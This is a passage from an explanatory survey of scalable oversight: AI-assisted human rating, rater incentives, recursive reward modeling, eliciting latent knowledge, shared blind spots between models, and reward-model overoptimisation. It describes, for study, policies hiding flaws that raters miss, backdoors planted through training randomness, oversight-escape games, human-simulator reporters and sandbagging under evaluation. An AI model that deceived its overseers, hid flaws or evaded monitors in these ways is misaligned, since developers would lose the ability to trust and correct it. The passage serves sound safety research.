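The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and is not itself published. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but followed it when it was wrong. A confidence score didn't prevent this, even though the score for these sentences was always low. Showing only the verdict and score, without evidence, also led to significant over-reliance. The verdict alone also lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes, but not significantly.

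Showing raters quotations without the AI's conclusion was the only form of help that improved ratings when the AI was right and didn't worsen them when it was wrong. The quotations may often have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The researchers sorted cases by whether the AI's conclusion was right, so the experiment can't show how raters cope with misleading quotations.

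The two opposing analyses resembled a one-round debate, and raters may have ignored them. The analyses contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

The benefit of the quotations did not last. In a follow-up open to people who had already taken part, the majority vote with quotations was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, bringing overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice probably explains some of that accuracy. By a later round, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% over all sentences, and the combined system was about equally accurate with the quotations (90.5%) and without them (90.3%). The full output with its confidence score now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who chose an assistant by testing it on new raters would have to test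 it again a few months later.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Some raters may copy the AI because checking it is tedious. The usual remedy is to pay for correct ratings, but Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this becomes increasingly expensive as the AI improves.

A simple version of their model shows why. The AI is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1, catches that share of the AI's mistakes, and bears a cost of e²/2. The developer pays R for each correct rating. The rater's expected payoff is

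R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2,

which is highest when e = R × p. To get the rater to catch half the mistakes, the developer must therefore pay 0.5/p per correct rating. That is 5 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time, on a scale where full effort costs the rater 0.5. A rater who does nothing at all still collects the payment on 99% of tasks in the second case, so the developer mostly pays for the AI's work.

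More elaborate payment rules don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues consider every rule that pays more for more correct ratings and never charges the rater, including spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other raters. For raters who maximise their expected income, the necessary payment grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. This minimum grows much more slowly than 1/p, but it still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

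Their solution is to create mistakes for the rater to catch. In a small share ρ of tasks, called *sentinel tasks*, the system deliberately shows a wrong AI answer and pays the rater a bonus b for correcting it. In the simple model, effort becomes e = ρ × b, which doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. If one task in 20 is a sentinel task, a bonus of 10 gets the rater to catch half the mistakes. Raters then earn the bonus on half of the sentinel tasks, so it costs an average of 0.25 per task across all tasks, however rarely the AI is wrong.

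Sentinel tasks contain planted flaws, which developers use to decide raters' pay rather than to measure the raters. These tasks only work if raters can't tell them from ordinary ones. A developer can make them by adding mistakes to the AI's answers or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Invented mistakes are easier to produce in quantity, but real ones are more like the mistakes that raters need to catch.

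The experiments give some reason to doubt the theory's assumption that raters who try harder will catch more mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* offered to double the pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy. Raters without assistance improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them as much as before. Raters with any form of help also spent longer on each sentence than those without, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the later participants earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer, yet research still made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. Money can get raters to read more carefully, but that may not help if careful reading makes them more likely to believe the AI.

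### Asking raters to choose a label

An easier approach is to change what the rater has to click. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, developed to evaluate AI applications in the public sector. An AI judge marks the claims in each answer and suggests a label. The rater must then choose a label from the full set of options, rather than just approve or reject the suggestion. Tan and colleagues intend this to reduce automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct.

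One tool shows reviewers a label suggested by an AI judge, then uses the reviewers' labels to decide which AI judges are reliable enough to score the remaining answers. If reviewers copied a judge's suggestions, the tool would partly be checking that judge against its own labels. Eight people tried the tool for three weeks, and five of the six who answered a questionnaire found their evaluations more efficient, but the trial had no comparison group and did not test the accuracy of the labels.

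Raters could also commit to a decision before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research which found that this can reduce over-reliance. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies recorded a first guess and still moved towards wrong answers. A guess about Lojban grammar is easy to abandon, so the method may work better for raters who know something about the subject.

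### Four supervisors and one critique

Even when raters don't see the assistant's verdict, the assistant still chooses what to mention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small trial with a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Four human reviewers had originally given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. In the trial, ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique without a score, and four new people who rated the paper based on that critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6.

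Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique, with its long list of strengths and weaknesses, may have anchored everyone near the borderline. Only two of the four looked at the paper itself. But the trial involved one paper and did not record what the supervisors paid attention to, and four new people might have agreed by chance. All four found the work easier than ordinary reviewing. Three thought their output was better, while the fourth thought it was worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

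If one critique does lead raters to the same answer, their agreement is misleading. Developers often treat agreement as a sign of reliable ratings, and a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater because different people make different mistakes. In the Google DeepMind follow-up, voting raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%. But if four programmers read the same list of problems and it omits the security hole, they could all approve the change, and their vote would be little more reliable than one programmer's rating. Giving each rater a different critique might preserve some of the benefit of voting.

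### What people add when the AI is more accurate

People may soon add very little to an AI rater's accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people were less accurate than the AI rater over the full set of sentences, even with its help. They raised overall accuracy only by taking over the 15% of sentences on which its confidence was low, and the gain was two to four percentage points. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, and a newer model might leave fewer sentences on which people do better. The reanalysis of Bowman's experiment also suggests that people will add less over time, since knowledge that only the person has becomes rarer as models learn more.

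The DeepMind researchers nevertheless expect people to remain necessary, for three reasons. People and AI systems have different weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one may not fool the other. An advanced AI rater might also sabotage the ratings, and developers have much more experience guarding against untrustworthy people than against untrustworthy models. Finally, people are the authority on what people want. An AI rater can look up whether a sentence is true, but whether a date parser should reject an ambiguous date or guess its meaning depends on what its users and maintainers prefer.

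This last argument is the most durable, but it does not justify every human rating. Under it, a person's considered judgement is authoritative, and a rating made after 15 minutes can be a poor estimate of that judgement. An AI system might be better than the programmer at predicting what the programmer would conclude after weeks of thought. People would then be most useful for giving a smaller number of careful ratings that developers could use to check the AI rater, including on cases where it is confident.

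Those ratings would have to be very accurate. Suppose a developer draws 200 of the sentences that the DeepMind rater was confident about. The rater would be wrong on about 15 of them. Reviewers who were right 80% of the time would catch 12 of those mistakes but wrongly dispute 37 of the 185 correct verdicts. About three-quarters of their objections would be mistaken, and the developer would need better reviewers to identify the mistaken ones.

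## Training the assistants, and getting them to say what they know

Training the assistant also takes ratings. OpenAI made CriticGPT's critiques easier to rate by planting bugs in code, but a developer who needs help judging work that people can't judge alone usually won't know where the flaws are. The best-known answer is to train assistants in stages, so that each one helps people rate the next.

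### From easy tasks to hard ones

Leike and colleagues call this *recursive reward modeling*. Every stage is ordinary RLHF, and only the help available to the rater changes. For the coding agent, the stages might look like this.

1. People rate a first model, A₁, without help. It looks for dates that make a parser return the wrong day, and the programmer can check each one by running it.
2. People rate a second model, A₂, with A₁'s help. A₂ reviews changes of about twenty lines, and A₁ supplies dates that test what A₂ claims.
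3. People rate a third model, A₃, with A₂'s help. A₃ writes changes that span many files, and A₂ reviews them piece by piece.
4. The developer continues in the same way, with each model helping people rate the next.

Each assistant's task must be simpler than the task it helps to rate. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. The assistants that help to rate its novels summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks covers one aspect of the book and takes far less writing than a novel. Leike and colleagues expect that in practice developers might train all the agents together, and that the agents might even be copies of one model.

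The person does a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage, but somebody still has to decide what to check. If no assistant looks at security, the policy isn't penalized for writing insecure code. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions.

*Iterated amplification*, a related scheme of Christiano's, also uses each model to help train the next. In its best-known form, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to copies of the current model and combines the answers. A new model then learns to imitate the result. This training doesn't push the new model to do better than the team it imitates, whereas in recursive reward modeling the new model finds its own answers and the team only rates them. Leike and colleagues class recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification that replaces imitation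 with reward modeling. The change helps only if people and their assistants can judge answers that they couldn't have produced.

### Where judging is easier than doing

Leike defended this premise in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI. He first cites the large class of formal problems like the round trip described earlier, then turns to companies, which can't spend as long evaluating their employees as the employees spend working. If these shorter evaluations were uninformative, he argues, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that didn't evaluate their employees would outcompete those that did.

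His most specific evidence comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight.

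The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, because they would both reject most of them. Agreement also shows only that reviewers are consistent, and they could consistently reward polished papers with hidden mistakes. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

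He also gives counterexamples. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers can compare smartphones but can't test a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, and he says the supplement market is often full of poor products as a result. A developer whose raters can't check some quality of the work should likewise expect training to often produce work that is poor in that respect.

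Two of his exceptions apply to code. The first is work designed to deceive. An AI system could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would approve the training code. The second is code that nobody may run before reviewing it, because it might contain an attack. The programmer caught the malformed date by trying it. If the programmer couldn't run the code, rewriting the function may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

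Critics add that some questions don't break down into easier ones. Saunders, Leike and colleagues give the example of judging a plan to solve climate change. This may require answering complex economic questions, whose answers may depend on predictions about the climate.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, makes a broader objection in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which is that someone overseeing a system smarter than they are has no reliable way to learn the right answer, because the system's work may be too complex to follow and its flaws too subtle to notice. Hubinger thought that people could still understand what the models of late 2025 were doing by reading the record of their work, so success with those models is little evidence of success with smarter ones. Leike's everyday examples have the same limitation. Reviewers and managers mostly judge people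 of roughly their own ability, and football fans can judge players who are far better than they are because there is a scoreboard.

Leike replies that if judging AI safety research were no easier than doing it, human researchers would be stuck too, since a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. That is a fair reply for research by honest people, who try to make their work easy to check. But training can push a policy to make its work harder to check, because it rewards flaws that raters miss.

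### How mistakes pass from one level to the next

A poor assistant worsens the ratings used to train the next model, which may then become the next assistant. Whether mistakes grow or shrink along this chain depends mostly on how many inherited mistakes each level corrects, as two invented cases show.

| Level | Error if each level adds 10% and removes half of what it inherits | Error if each level is 90% accurate and corrects nothing |
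|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 27% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 34% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 41% |
| Many | 20% | Approaches 100% |

In the first case, each level adds error *a* and removes a share *c* of the error it inherits, so the error settles at *a*/*c*. With *a* at 10% and *c* at one half, that is 20%. If each level removed only a fifth of the inherited error, it would settle at 50%. In the second case, a mistake at any level makes the final result wrong, so the chance that all five levels are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

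To correct more mistakes, Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents at each level and training agents to look for errors from the level below. Both methods work only if the error is detectable at a later level.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on chains of this kind. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a more capable system that tries to escape oversight, the Houdini. Each language model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess uses. The Guard's chance of winning is

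1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where H and G are the two players' ratings at that game. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. This let them estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

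| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, so the much higher figure for debate is less impressive than it looks next to the others. As the gap grows, success at debate falls towards 50%, and success at the other games generally falls too.

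These estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game. Extra steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, each point of general ability is worth one point at the game, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable. In a single step the two differences cancel, so the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer wins each of the two steps 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With four steps, it wins each one 85% of the time but all four only 52% of the time. If the game favours the Houdini when both sides are equally capable, a single step appears to be best.

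Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, another game they studied, the attacker gained more from ability than the reviewer did. More capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them any better.

The percentages themselves are poor forecasts. The models misbehaved because a prompt told them to, people could often spot the backdoors easily, and the calculation treats each step as independent. In a real chain, an assistant that learned from a deceived rater could pass the deception on.

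### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

An assistant can also know about a flaw and not tell the rater. Saunders and colleagues measured how often this happens by having one model write summaries, predict whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques. They compared how well the model detected flaws with how well it stated them in its critiques.

1. The model writes two summaries in answer to the same question.
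2. To measure detection, the researchers keep the summary that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
3. To measure stating, the model writes a critique of each summary. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious flaw.
4. People rate the summaries kept by each method. The *discriminator-critique gap* is how much better the summaries chosen by detection are.

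Both methods start with the same summaries and the same model, so a positive gap suggests that the model has useful information it leaves out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries, and it stayed about the same across five models of different sizes, even though the larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

On artificial tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and reading comprehension, where critiques picked better answers than detection did. The critique method has a small advantage because the model can offer an uncertain complaint and let the person decide whether it is valid. With larger models, the gap seemed to shrink on most of these tasks, but it grew on reading comprehension.

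The gap for summaries may overstate how much the model detected but did not report. The model could have marked a summary down because it recognised the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, without detecting any particular flaw. The human raters were also unreliable, as their record on planted flaws showed.

In a 2022 essay, Leike called the gap surprisingly small. He wrote that OpenAI had since struggled to find a clear example of it, even with coding problems made for the purpose, but he worried that the gap didn't shrink in larger models. In a 2023 interview, he described a way to measure the gap with planted flaws. The developer trains a model to tell the original code from a copy with a bug added, then checks how often the model's critiques mention the bug. Suppose the model picks the right version in 90 of 100 pairs. Since it would guess correctly in about half of the pairs where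 it missed the bug, it probably recognised about 80 bugs. If its critiques mention 60, it detected about 20 that it didn't report.

Leike argues that a small gap would be reassuring even if the policy were malicious. A policy that hides an attack in its code presumably knows about it, so another copy of the same model would also know about it and mention it when asked for a critique.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, the interviewer, Filan, worried that if raters reward critiques that merely sound good, the assistant will learn to write them, and people who use it will get better at finding problems that only sound real. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and proposed deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the oversight catches it. He also argued that planted flaws give reliable labels, because a person who knows what the supposed flaw is can check that it makes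 the work worse.

### When nobody can check the answer

That check is impossible if no person can verify the flaw. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this case through a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. An AI system controls the vault's defences and predicts what its cameras will show. Some of its available actions would tamper with the cameras so that they still show the diamond after a thief has taken it. The system "knows" about the theft in the sense that its internal prediction includes it, and the problem is to get the system to report this to people.

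The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions about the system's predictions, using cases that people can check. But two very different reporters can pass this training. The *direct translator* reports what the system predicts, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters' answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

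| | Diamond is there | Diamond is gone, but the cameras show it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes |

A code-review assistant that is asked whether the parser accepts invalid dates could learn to report what it found, or to say what the programmer will believe after fifteen minutes. The first assistant reports on U(a) and the second, a human simulator, predicts H(a). The human simulator has an advantage in training because it gets full marks even where the programmer is wrong. Better help for the programmer reduces the number of such cases, but the human simulator can still match every wrong label that remains.

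Researchers have proposed ways to favour the direct translator, and critics have looked for dishonest reporters that would pass each test. One proposal was to reward answers that are hard to predict, since the simulator ignores much of what the system knows. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could use the ignored information as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the camera footage, which would make its answers vary without making them more truthful. The centre's later proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish a system that predicts the diamond will stay from one that predicts it will only appear to stay.

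Leike's reply to the problem is practical. Suppose the agent writes code that works only if some large number is prime. The agent has a reliable intuition that the number is prime, but no evidence. The assistant can point out the missing evidence, and the programmer rejects the code. This is safe whether the agent was right or lying, but it wastes good work whenever the agent was right. Leike thinks developers could accept this waste in AI safety research, which doesn't have to compete in a market.

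The reply is weaker for a case he takes from the same literature, in which a system designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but can't explain them. People could reject all such drugs or test them in trials, but trials might miss side effects that take many years to appear.

Experiments with language models give some grounds for optimism. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could usually still recover the right answer, especially from the middle layers.

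*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. Methods that examined the model's internal workings also helped, but less. In both experiments, the researchers had put the knowledge there themselves, so they could tell when a method found it. With a real drug or a very large code change, a developer would have nothing to compare the answer with.

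*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make a model generalise past its raters. During training, the model learns to produce work suited to evaluators of different quality. In use, the developer asks for work that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model might respond with what it knows to be true, or with what would satisfy a more demanding person looking at the same cameras. The developer could not tell from the training examples which it had learned to do.

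### When the policy and the assistant have the same blind spots

An assistant can't report a flaw that it doesn't detect, and it may be worst at detecting the flaws its own policy makes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

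(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above 82%, out of a possible 18, so the score is 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so a model that checked the other by answering the questions itself would miss 55% of the other's mistakes. A checker whose mistakes were unrelated would miss 10%. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

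Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). The same bias appeared between models from different families, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully remove it.

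Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. These results are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and the models are now old. They could not show that similarity causes the bias, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

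This result complicates Leike's argument for using a copy of the policy as its critic. A copy should be able to recognise an attack that the policy planted on purpose, but it will tend to share the policy's unintentional mistakes. If the coding agent overlooked the fact that the clocks change, a copy may well overlook it too. A different model is more likely to catch the mistake, but it may lack the knowledge to recognise a deliberate attack. A developer worried about both attacks and mistakes would therefore want to use a copy and a different model as critics.

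Shared blind spots also let error accumulate across levels. In the first invented case, each level added 10% error and the next removed half of it, so the total settled at 20%. Suppose instead that 2 of those 10 percentage points come from mistakes that none of the models can detect. The detectable error settles at 16%, but the undetectable error grows by two points at every level. Total error reaches about 26% after five levels and 36% after ten, and it keeps growing.

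### Plans and doubts in 2026

In January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard, fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. They had not made much progress and didn't know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that give the assistant more room to reason don't help much.

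Leike was nevertheless more optimistic about alignment than ever, partly because he had a more modest goal than supervising superhuman systems directly. He wanted to build a model that was as good as people at safety research and trustworthy enough to take over the work. People could still read and understand its work because it would be in their own field. Where its judgement was weak, they could let it try many ideas, keep the interesting results and have it replicate them several times.

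A commenter on the essay questions whether replication would help. The commenter argues that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model may repeat the same mistake. Goel and colleagues' findings give this some support, although they concern multiple-choice questions. The commenter adds that even a routine programming task involves dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can find and check every doubtful one.

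Hubinger calls for oversight methods that keep improving without human labels, and for training that makes models report their knowledge and intentions honestly. He thinks looking inside models may become important, because a more capable model can get better at behaving well during a test without necessarily getting better at avoiding thoughts about the test.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) describes an *oversight assistant* that Transluce, an AI research organisation, intends to build. The assistant would answer questions about another model's behaviour, such as whether that model deliberately does worse when it believes it is being tested. To try to avoid human labels, Transluce plans to give the assistant questions that a computer can answer.

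The assistant would first turn the question into a short program. In Steinhardt's example, the program generates 20 coding tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with a label saying it is a safety evaluation. Another model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. Transluce would run a very large number of such programs, many based on published papers, and train the assistant to predict some of their outputs from the others. Later training would reward it for solving harder problems whose answers a program can check, and teach it to handle questions in ordinary language. A person could run the program to check the assistant's answer.

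Steinhardt writes that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because they record what each program actually returned. That removes the rater's mistakes from this part of the training, but the program in the example still uses a language model to rate skill. If that model misses the same errors as the model under test, the program will return a wrong score and the data will record it. Someone also has to decide whether the program's result answers the question. A drop of 1.5 points could mean that the model is deliberately underperforming, or that the label has confused it.

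The assistant would also answer a different question from the programmer's. It could help a developer discover that a coding agent writes worse code when it predicts that nobody will check, which could lead the programmer to review the agent's changes more carefully. No short program returns the true value of a code change, so somebody would still have to judge whether the date parser is good.

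## Turning ratings into a reward and optimising it

Once raters have judged enough of the agent's changes, with or without AI help, the developer fits a reward model to their ratings and trains the agent to score highly on it. This process nearly eliminates some rating mistakes and makes others worse.

### From choices to scores

Raters usually pick the better of two changes, so the developer has to turn choices into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers action a to action b at

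P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

How often one action wins against another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two actions with equal scores each win half the time. An action that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%.

For a single pair, the fit takes one line. Suppose raters compare a sound fix with a change that lets malformed dates through, and choose the sound fix in 90 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting gap makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share:

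r(sound) − r(flawed) = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20.

A real reward model is a neural network that reads the text of a change. Training adjusts it to make thousands of recorded choices as probable as possible.

If raters are tired and 20% of their choices flip at random, the sound fix wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. The gap shrinks to 1.05, less than half its previous size, but the sound fix still scores higher. Random flips can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the choices.

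Most raters can also make the same mistake. For example, 60% of raters might prefer the flawed change if it is shorter and has a more reassuring explanation.

| Raters' choices | Share choosing the sound fix | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 90% | +2.20 |
| 20% flipped at random | 74% | +1.05 |
| 60% prefer the flawed change | 40% | −0.41 |

More data makes this worse, because it gives the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. With 11 comparisons, the majority would favour the sound fix about a quarter of the time, by luck. With 101 comparisons, that chance falls to about 2%, and with 1,001 it is almost zero.

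For assisted rating, this means removing shared errors matters more than removing noise. An assistant that only makes raters more consistent saves money, because randomly flipping 20% of ratings nearly triples the comparisons needed to settle a close call, but the developer could get the same benefit by buying more ratings. More ratings would not fix the shared mistake. A critique that persuaded half the raters who chose the flawed change to switch would raise the sound fix's share from 40% to 70% and the gap to +0.85. A developer choosing between assistants should therefore test them on flaws that most raters miss, because average accuracy doesn't distinguish these from occasional slips.

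Noise can still do harm if it affects some qualities more than others. Suppose raters who made no mistakes would choose a secure change over an insecure one 90% of the time and a tidy change over an untidy one 70% of the time. Tidiness is easy to see, but security is so hard to check that 40% of those choices flip. The reward gap for security shrinks to 0.32, while the one for tidiness stays at 0.85. If the rewards for the two qualities add up, a tidy, insecure change outscores an untidy, secure one by about 0.5, even though most raters chose correctly on each quality.

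### When raters disagree

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Some users want the date parser to reject an ambiguous date, and others want it to guess. The reward model receives their choices but not their reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*, which can include who the rater is, which instructions they followed and what situation they had in mind. The paper shows that a reward model fitted in the usual way then ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

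How often an option wins is a poor measure of how much it matters to the people who choose it. Suppose 20% of the library's users process unreliable files, and strict checking is worth 10 points to each of them. The other 80% find lenient checking slightly more convenient, by 1 point each. Averaged over all users, strict checking is worth 2 points and lenient checking 0.8. But 80% of raters choose the lenient version, so the reward model scores it 1.39 higher. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, low-income students are a minority who care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants (US federal grants for students in need), and the fitted reward gives that information too little weight.

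With three options, the reward model can give the highest score to one that loses a direct vote against another. Suppose three raters rank versions of the parser A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. Version A beats each of the others by three votes to two. But if every rater compares every pair, B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins only six, so B gets the highest score. Without C, A would have scored highest. The choice of which versions to compare can therefore change which one scores highest, even if no rater's preferences change.

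*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains such a voting rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. It also repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution about applying voting theory here. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous variety of answers, and the model changes while people are still rating.

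Whether the rater had an assistant is another piece of hidden context. Suppose 30% of ratings come with a critique that exposes the hole in the parser, and all of those raters choose the sound fix. If 60% of the other raters choose the flawed change, the sound fix wins 58% of comparisons overall, which gives it a reward only 0.32 higher. A developer who had recorded which ratings were assisted could give them more weight.

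*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each action instead of one number. The developer can tell from a wide range that raters disagree, but somebody still has to decide whose preference should count.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some tasks need more knowledge than any one rater has. A fault in a large system might come from the database, the network code or the date parser, and an engineer who knows only one of these may be unable to find the cause but may still be able to say that the fault isn't in their part. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to use such answers.

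The method applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to one expert's field. For each question, the developer picks an expert at random and asks whether the answer lies in that expert's field. A yes gives the correct answer. A no only rules out one option, but many of them together reveal how accurate an AI system is. If the system avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of the questions, then

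accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

The formula works because a wrong answer has a 1/(K − 1) chance of being the one the expert ruled out. With four options, a system that is right 70% of the time chooses the ruled-out option on a third of the remaining 30%, or 10% of all questions. So q is 90%, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. With K possible answers, an equally precise estimate takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many labels, which is about 3.9 times as many for the system in the example. The researchers also tested Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the AI system was right only about 20% of the time, so the developer would need 71 times as many. Their remedy is to combine an estimate from a few full answers with one from many "no" answers, weighting each by its precision.

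On medical abstracts, the system's estimated accuracy was 70.4% using full answers, 68.8% using exclusions alone and 69.7% using both. But no experts took part in these tests. The researchers derived the exclusions from the correct answers in existing benchmarks, so the simulated experts never made a mistake. The paper also reports that exclusions can serve as a training signal, but this training was an automated search for better ways to organise calls to a language model. The search used estimated accuracy to choose which arrangement to keep, and the model itself did not change.

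The idea suits fault-finding better than rating, because the possible answers to "which component caused this?" can be listed, unlike the answers to "how good is this change?" A change can also pass every specialist's check and still fail because of how the parts interact.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Even a reward model without systematic bias overstates the quality of the actions it selects. The simplest case is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy produces n actions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. WebGPT used it to pick one answer out of 64.

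Suppose the true value of the agent's changes is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's error has the same distribution and is independent of the value. The score is the sum of value and error, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 changes scores about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of that score, about 1.8, is true value and the rest is error.

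| Standard deviation of the error | Score of the best of 100 | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect scores) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The least accurate reward model ranks the worst change first and gives it a higher score than the other models give their top-ranked changes, so a developer can't tell from a high reward whether training has gone well.

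When the errors are normal, more selection still helps. The top-rated of 10,000 changes would score 5.4 and be worth about 2.7. But this depends on very large errors being as rare as very large true values. Suppose instead that the errors have a heavier tail, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. One change in 100 then has an error above 10, while only about one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5, so a change that scores 12 is almost always an ordinary one with a huge error. The top-rated of 100 changes is worth only about 0.3, and the top-rated of 10,000 about 0.03. Selecting harder now makes the result worse, and in the limit the chosen change is no better than average.

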